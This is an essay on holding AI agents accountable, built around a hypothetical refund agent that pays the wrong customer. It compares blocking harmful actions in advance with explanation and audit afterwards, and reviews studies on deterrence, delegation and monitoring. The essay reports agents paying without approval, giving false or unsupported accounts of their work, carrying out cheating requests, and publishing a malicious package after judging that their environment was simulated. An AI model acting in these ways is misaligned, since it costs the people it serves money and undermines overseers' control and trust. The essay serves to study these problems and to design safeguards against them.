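| The agent's statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The carrier reported a collection for the other customer's order." | Inputs: read the carrier's signed message |
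| "I compared the report with the customer's receipt." | Actions: see whether the agent opened the receipt before it paid |
| "I did not wait for approval because the refund was nearly overdue." | Reruns: remove the deadline and see whether the agent still pays |

Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the records made before it. It caught 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. A strong model simply asked to find such claims caught 60 per cent. The scores cover only claims that the available records could settle, so the detector would not help if the log omitted the evidence needed to check a claim.

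Testing the third statement in the table requires an experiment. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the general method, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Suppose the agent pays without approval in 80 of 100 reruns with its original inputs. If the number falls to 10 when the deadline is removed, the deadline probably mattered. If it stays near 80, the stated reason may be false, or the deadline may have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient. The investigator would then have to remove other possible reasons, separately and together.

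Models can help design these experiments. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could propose a small edit to the input that would change their own answer. Larger models were much better at this. The support agent could similarly name the smallest change to the carrier's report that would have made it wait.

If the retailer passes the agent's explanation on to the customer without checking it, the retailer is itself making a claim that it doesn't know to be true.

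### An experiment with known causes

The existing studies test quiz answers, predictions and work reports separately. To find out whether explanations help in a dispute, researchers could run a support agent on simulated returns and plant the causes of its mistakes. Depending on the run, the cause would be a wrong order number in the carrier's message, ambiguous instructions to the agent, or a misleading message from a different customer. Researchers could then rerun each case without the planted cause to check that it had produced the mistake.

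Investigators would then try to identify each cause. One group would have only the log of inputs and actions, a second would also have the reasoning the agent wrote at the time, and a third would have the log and an explanation the agent gave after the complaint. If the log alone led to the right cause in 60 per cent of cases, about 150 cases per group would usually be enough to detect an improvement to 75 per cent. The researchers should also count how often an explanation convinced investigators of a false cause, because an average improvement could hide many such errors. If that happened often, auditors could record a provisional conclusion from the log before questioning the agent.

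## Does answering afterwards restrain conduct, or must harmful acts be blocked first?

Even if the support agent explained the payment truthfully, the $1,900 would already have left the retailer's account. The explanation might help the retailer fix the fault, but it won't help prevent the next mistake unless somebody acts on it or people take more care because they expect to have to answer for their actions. Those who put prevention first doubt that this happens often enough, and would rather have the payment system block the payment.

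### The case for blocking first

Some harm is permanent. The retailer may recover its money from the customer who received it, but it cannot restore a crushed sofa or take back a home address that its agent has sent to a stranger.

Agents also act faster than people can complain. An agent that pays a refund every three seconds makes 1,200 payments an hour. If a faulty update made it send $190 to the wrong customer each time, the retailer would lose $228,000 in the first hour, probably before anyone noticed.

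A fine does not deter software, because software has no money of its own to lose. A limit in the payment system works whatever the agent is trying to do, even if the operator is anonymous or bankrupt. Checking a payment against the limit takes only milliseconds.

A program often lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule well. In *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues write that many security researchers have a "utopian dream" of a digital world in which nobody can break the rules. Copyright law, for example, allows some copying as fair use, but readers have to see a document before they can decide whether they need permission to use it. A physician may need another practice's records to treat a patient in an emergency, and no access-control system can verify that the emergency is real. Feigenbaum and colleagues would grant access once the physician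 gave a medical ID and a short reason. Auditors would review the log later, and the professional consequences of lying would discourage abuse.

Checking everything in advance can also cost more than it saves. Banks often don't verify the signatures on small cheques unless a dispute arises. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that, for very small payments in an online game, a warning should appear only when the total passes a limit.

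The retailer would face the same difficulty if it allowed refunds only to the account that paid for the order. This rule would stop many misdirected payments, but it would also block a refund to a customer who has since closed that account. An employee could look into her case and make an exception.

### Rules that people can break

Chopra and Singh argue that people should be able to break a rule and then explain why. In their example, a nurse gives a patient a drug without authorisation and saves the patient's life. The nurse must account for the violation, but the hospital may decide to reward the nurse. Similarly, a patient may trust a physician less after a missed appointment, then trust them more on learning that the physician was treating an emergency. If people often have good reason to break the same rule, its users may want to change it.

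This is also their objection to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Singh and Chopra (2020), in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications*, point out that nobody can override such a program while it is running. Their main example is the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain until an attacker exploited a flaw and took $50 million. *Hercule* (2021) explains that the program defines what the parties agreed, so the parties have no recourse when it does something they never intended. Ethereum's users reversed the theft only because a large share of them agreed to continue the ledger from an earlier point, which also discarded legitimate transactions.

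Singh and Chopra instead propose a "compact", which states what each party should do but leaves them to do it. A program compares the compact with recorded events and reports any violations to the parties. In one of their examples, a holiday rental bans overnight visitors, but the adult guests have to go to hospital and hire a babysitter to stay with their children. The program correctly reports a violation, and the people involved can decide whether it matters. They can also correct a false report, such as a smoke alarm set off by a deep fryer.

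The DAO shows that people need a way to correct rules written as programs, but not that they can do without prevention, since a compact would have revealed the theft only after the money was gone. Singh and Chopra's own design includes some prevention, because its software rejects recorded events that fail its checks.

The rule-breakers in their examples are also all people. The retailer could therefore enforce the $200 limit strictly against its agent and let only employees override it. This removes much of the conflict between the two views, though an urgent refund would have to wait if no employee was available.

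### Whether accountability includes punishment

*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) defines accountability in terms of punishment. Someone is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is a nonzero chance that they are, or could be, punished. Punishment means the violator ends up worse off than if they had obeyed.

A fine counts as punishment only if it leaves the offender worse off than he would have been without the offense. In an example from Feigenbaum and colleagues, Bob steals a rare book, sells it for $5,000 and then wins $10,000 in a lottery. He would have won the lottery without the theft, so the $10,000 belongs on both sides of the comparison. A $4,000 fine would leave him $1,000 better off than if he had never stolen the book, so it would not count as punishment. A $6,000 fine would leave him $1,000 worse off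 and would count, even though he would still be richer than before the theft.

Punishment in this sense does not require anyone to judge or identify the offender. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who offer more or less than they think the item is worth do worse on average, even though nobody else knows that they misstated its value. This suggests that a website could let operators remain anonymous by taking a deposit from each agent and keeping it if the agent broke the site's rules. Someone would still have to judge whether the agent had broken them.

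Chopra and Singh reply that this approach confuses accountability with one of its possible results. The nurse is accountable even if the hospital rewards them. An organisation that wants penalties can add them as a separate requirement. For example, a hospital might commit to demoting any charge nurse who fails to report a free bed.

The disagreement is partly about words, and Feigenbaum and colleagues themselves ask whether "deterrence" would be a better term for what they describe. Chopra and Singh are right that the customer can demand an explanation before anyone has decided on a penalty. But whether the retailer takes more care next time may well depend on how large and likely the consequences are.

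### When a penalty deters

For somebody who weighs costs against benefits, a penalty deters a violation if:

`penalty × chance of being caught > gain from the violation`

Suppose it costs the retailer $30,000 a year to have employees approve large refunds, and a regulator would fine it $100,000 for skipping the approvals. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $10,000 and the retailer gains by breaking the rule. At 40 per cent, the expected fine is $40,000 and it is cheaper to obey. The fine needed to cancel the gain rises steeply as detection becomes less likely:

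| Chance of being caught | Fine that cancels a $30,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | About $33,000 |
| 30% | $100,000 |
| 10% | $300,000 |
| 1% | $3,000,000 |

A company with $200,000 in assets cannot pay more than that, so no fine will deter it unless the chance of being caught is above 15 per cent. Good records can raise that chance when a larger fine would achieve nothing. But the company controls its own logs and can lower the chance by recording less.

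A punishment too weak to deter can still satisfy the definition in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*. With a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine, the retailer would count as accountable, yet under the formula it would still expect to gain $29,000 a year from breaking the rule.

Deterrence fails in other ways too. Nobody at the retailer gained from paying the wrong customer, so a penalty could not have deterred the mistake itself. It could only have encouraged precautions, such as testing the agent or building in the limit. A manager who expects to change jobs before anyone reads the logs may ignore a penalty that would otherwise be large enough to deter them.

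### The people who deploy agents

Most forms of accountability do not improve people's judgment, according to research reviewed in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999). The review examined when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse, and whether it changes what people think or only what they say. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that for accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

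These conditions fit the model behind an experiment in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*. The model predicts that people who know their audience's view will simply move towards it, while people who don't know it will examine their own reasoning more critically. People who have already committed to a position will put their effort into defending it.

It would therefore be better to tell payments managers before they start work that an auditor will pick some of their approvals and ask for the reasons. If the auditor asks about a refund only after the customer complains, the manager has already approved it and will probably defend the decision. The auditor should not reveal a preference for quick refunds or low costs, because managers would probably supply whichever the auditor wanted.

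The auditor also has to decide whether to judge the manager's results or procedures. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. But people judged only on their procedures may put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers also cite studies in which accountability made people more risk-averse. A manager who answers for every mistaken refund might therefore start refusing refunds that the retailer owes.

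Research on judgment says less about whether people will use an agent to do something they know is wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in a set of 13 experiments. In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so a six paid six cents. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reports to a simple program. In a second study, with 801 people, delegation was optional, and the results were almost the same:

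| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The last figure probably overstates the dishonesty. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported rather than counting honest choices.

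Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. Participants in their experiment cheated even though their choices were recorded. A manager who tells an agent to "keep refund costs down" can similarly benefit when it turns away customers with valid claims, and the log will contain only a reasonable-sounding goal. The experiment gives some support to the case for explicit commitments, since people who had to spell out each rule were far more honest than those who set a dial, though still less honest than people who reported in person.

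The participants were individuals playing for a few cents, and the die-roll task had no fine for cheating. The results show how delegation can weaken restraint, but not how much restraint an audit would restore.

### Developers

There is less evidence about developers, and it comes mostly from individual cases. Uber made its test cars safer after the crash in Tempe, although prosecutors never charged the company. But it acted only after a public death, a settlement and the end of its tests in Arizona, so the case cannot show that the prospect of answering for a death would have led it to act sooner.

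The deterrence formula suggests why developers may be harder to restrain than deployers. Suppose a developer saves $500,000 by not testing an update, and the update costs each of 2,000 retailers $1,000. The total loss is $2 million, but each retailer's share is too small to justify much investigation. If a tenth of the retailers trace their losses to the update and recover them, the developer pays $200,000 and keeps $300,000 of what it saved. If the retailers compare their logs and half of them recover their losses, the developer pays $1 million, twice what it saved by not testing.

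If its contracts exclude liability, the developer may expect to pay nothing. It might still worry about losing customers, but only if they could tell that the update was to blame.

### The agents themselves

Researchers have tested penalties on language models in public goods games. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their own tokens and taking a share of everyone else's. When people play, the usual remedy is to let them pay to punish those who contribute little.

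In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation among language models at any size tested. Free riders who lost points retaliated against the cooperators who had punished them. A model with 32 billion parameters did aim its punishment at low contributors, but it is small by current standards, so the strongest models might behave differently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose in each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, and reasoning models became free riders.

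The points in these games exist only in the text the model reads, and losing them has no effect on the model once the game is over. A penalty can have a more lasting effect if it changes how the software learns. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) studied simulated networks of agents that learn from rewards. A supervising system logged their actions, estimated which agents were responsible for violations, and adjusted their rewards or modified their behaviour directly. Over 87,480 runs, this reduced the share of violations in 96 per cent of the 324 settings tested. The median reduction was 11.9 per cent, so most violations continued.

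Alqithami also proves a theorem that resembles the deterrence formula. If the expected cost of intervention exceeds what an adversary expects to gain, the long-run share of harmful interactions stays below 100 per cent. This guarantee is weak, since a share of 99 per cent would satisfy it. The "cost" also includes the supervisor's own computing and communication, and using more of either does not in itself make a violation less attractive.

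Language models may respond better to a clear prohibition than to a penalty. In later studies by Köbis and colleagues, people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, and some asked for as much cheating as possible. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of these requests, even though they lost money by refusing. Four models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross.

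A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models' behaviour. The most effective message came at the end of the user's request and stated that the agent was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". It usually reduced cheating without eliminating it. Compliance rates may differ for current models, but a company that replaces clerks with agents still needs to consider that some clerks would have refused an improper order.

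It is unclear whether models behave better when they believe that someone is watching. In Gema and colleagues' experiment on political preferences, telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did little to close the gap between what they disclosed about evidence from users and about evidence from tools. But beliefs about the setting may matter. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after concluding that the internet was simulated. A model that thinks it is in a test may believe both that researchers are watching and that its actions cannot hurt anyone, so we cannot tell from such cases how being watched affects its behavior.

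### What the refund agent should be free to do

For the support agent itself, the evidence favours prevention wherever a program can apply the rule and a mistake would be serious. Approval by an employee is better suited to cases that need judgment, but it can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose the agent misdirects one refund in 10,000, and an approval takes five minutes of an employee's time, or about $2. The expected loss on a $1,900 refund is then:

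`$1,900 × 1/10,000 = $0.19`

Approving every such refund would cost about ten times as much as it saved, even if the employee caught every mistake. It would pay only if the agent misdirected more than about one in 950. The error rate could easily be that high just after an update, when the records conflict, or when somebody is trying to deceive the agent. The retailer could therefore require approval in those situations and let the agent handle the rest:

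| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an account that did not pay for the order | Block, unless an employee records a reason for an exception | A program can compare the accounts |
| Sending a customer's address to anyone except the carrier | Block | Nobody can take the information back |
| Changing its own limits or deleting log entries | Block without exception | Either would disable other safeguards |
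| Ordering the disposal of a customer's property | Require approval | The loss is permanent, but disposal is sometimes right |
| Refunding more than $200 to the paying account | Require approval if records conflict and for some weeks after an update; otherwise log | The risk varies much more than the amount |
| Refunding up to $200 to the paying account | Log, and block once the day's total reaches a limit | One mistake is cheap, but a thousand are not |
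| Looking up an order or arranging a collection | Log | Mistakes are usually easy to correct |

The account check cannot catch an agent that has the wrong order from the start, so the payment system should also compare the carrier's report with the return booking and the customer's receipt. If the three records did not match, an employee would have to approve the payment.

The retailer should keep the $200 approval rule for all large refunds until it knows how often its agent makes mistakes. If it relaxes the rule, employees will have fewer refunds to approve and more time to think about each one.

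### An experiment to compare the two

Researchers could test the same support agent on simulated returns under three conditions. In the first, the payment system would block refunds that broke the rules. In the second, the agent could make any payment, but its instructions would state that an auditor would review every one. The third would have neither safeguard. Some returns should include a good reason to break a rule, such as a closed bank account, because a system that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect. The researchers would count both harmful payments and justified refunds that arrived late or not at all.

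To separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being in a test, researchers should make the returns look equally real in every group and change only the sentence about the auditor. If the agent made unapproved payments in 6 per cent of cases without that sentence, about 750 cases per group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 3 per cent.

The employees who set up and supervise the agent need a separate experiment. Some would learn before making their decisions that they would have to explain them to an auditor, some would learn this only afterwards, and the rest would face no questions. If advance notice prevented nearly as much harm as blocking and delayed fewer justified refunds, the retailer could rely more on answerability for losses it can repair. To test the effect on developers, retailers could pool their logs and see whether faulty updates became less common once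 a developer knew its customers were comparing logs.
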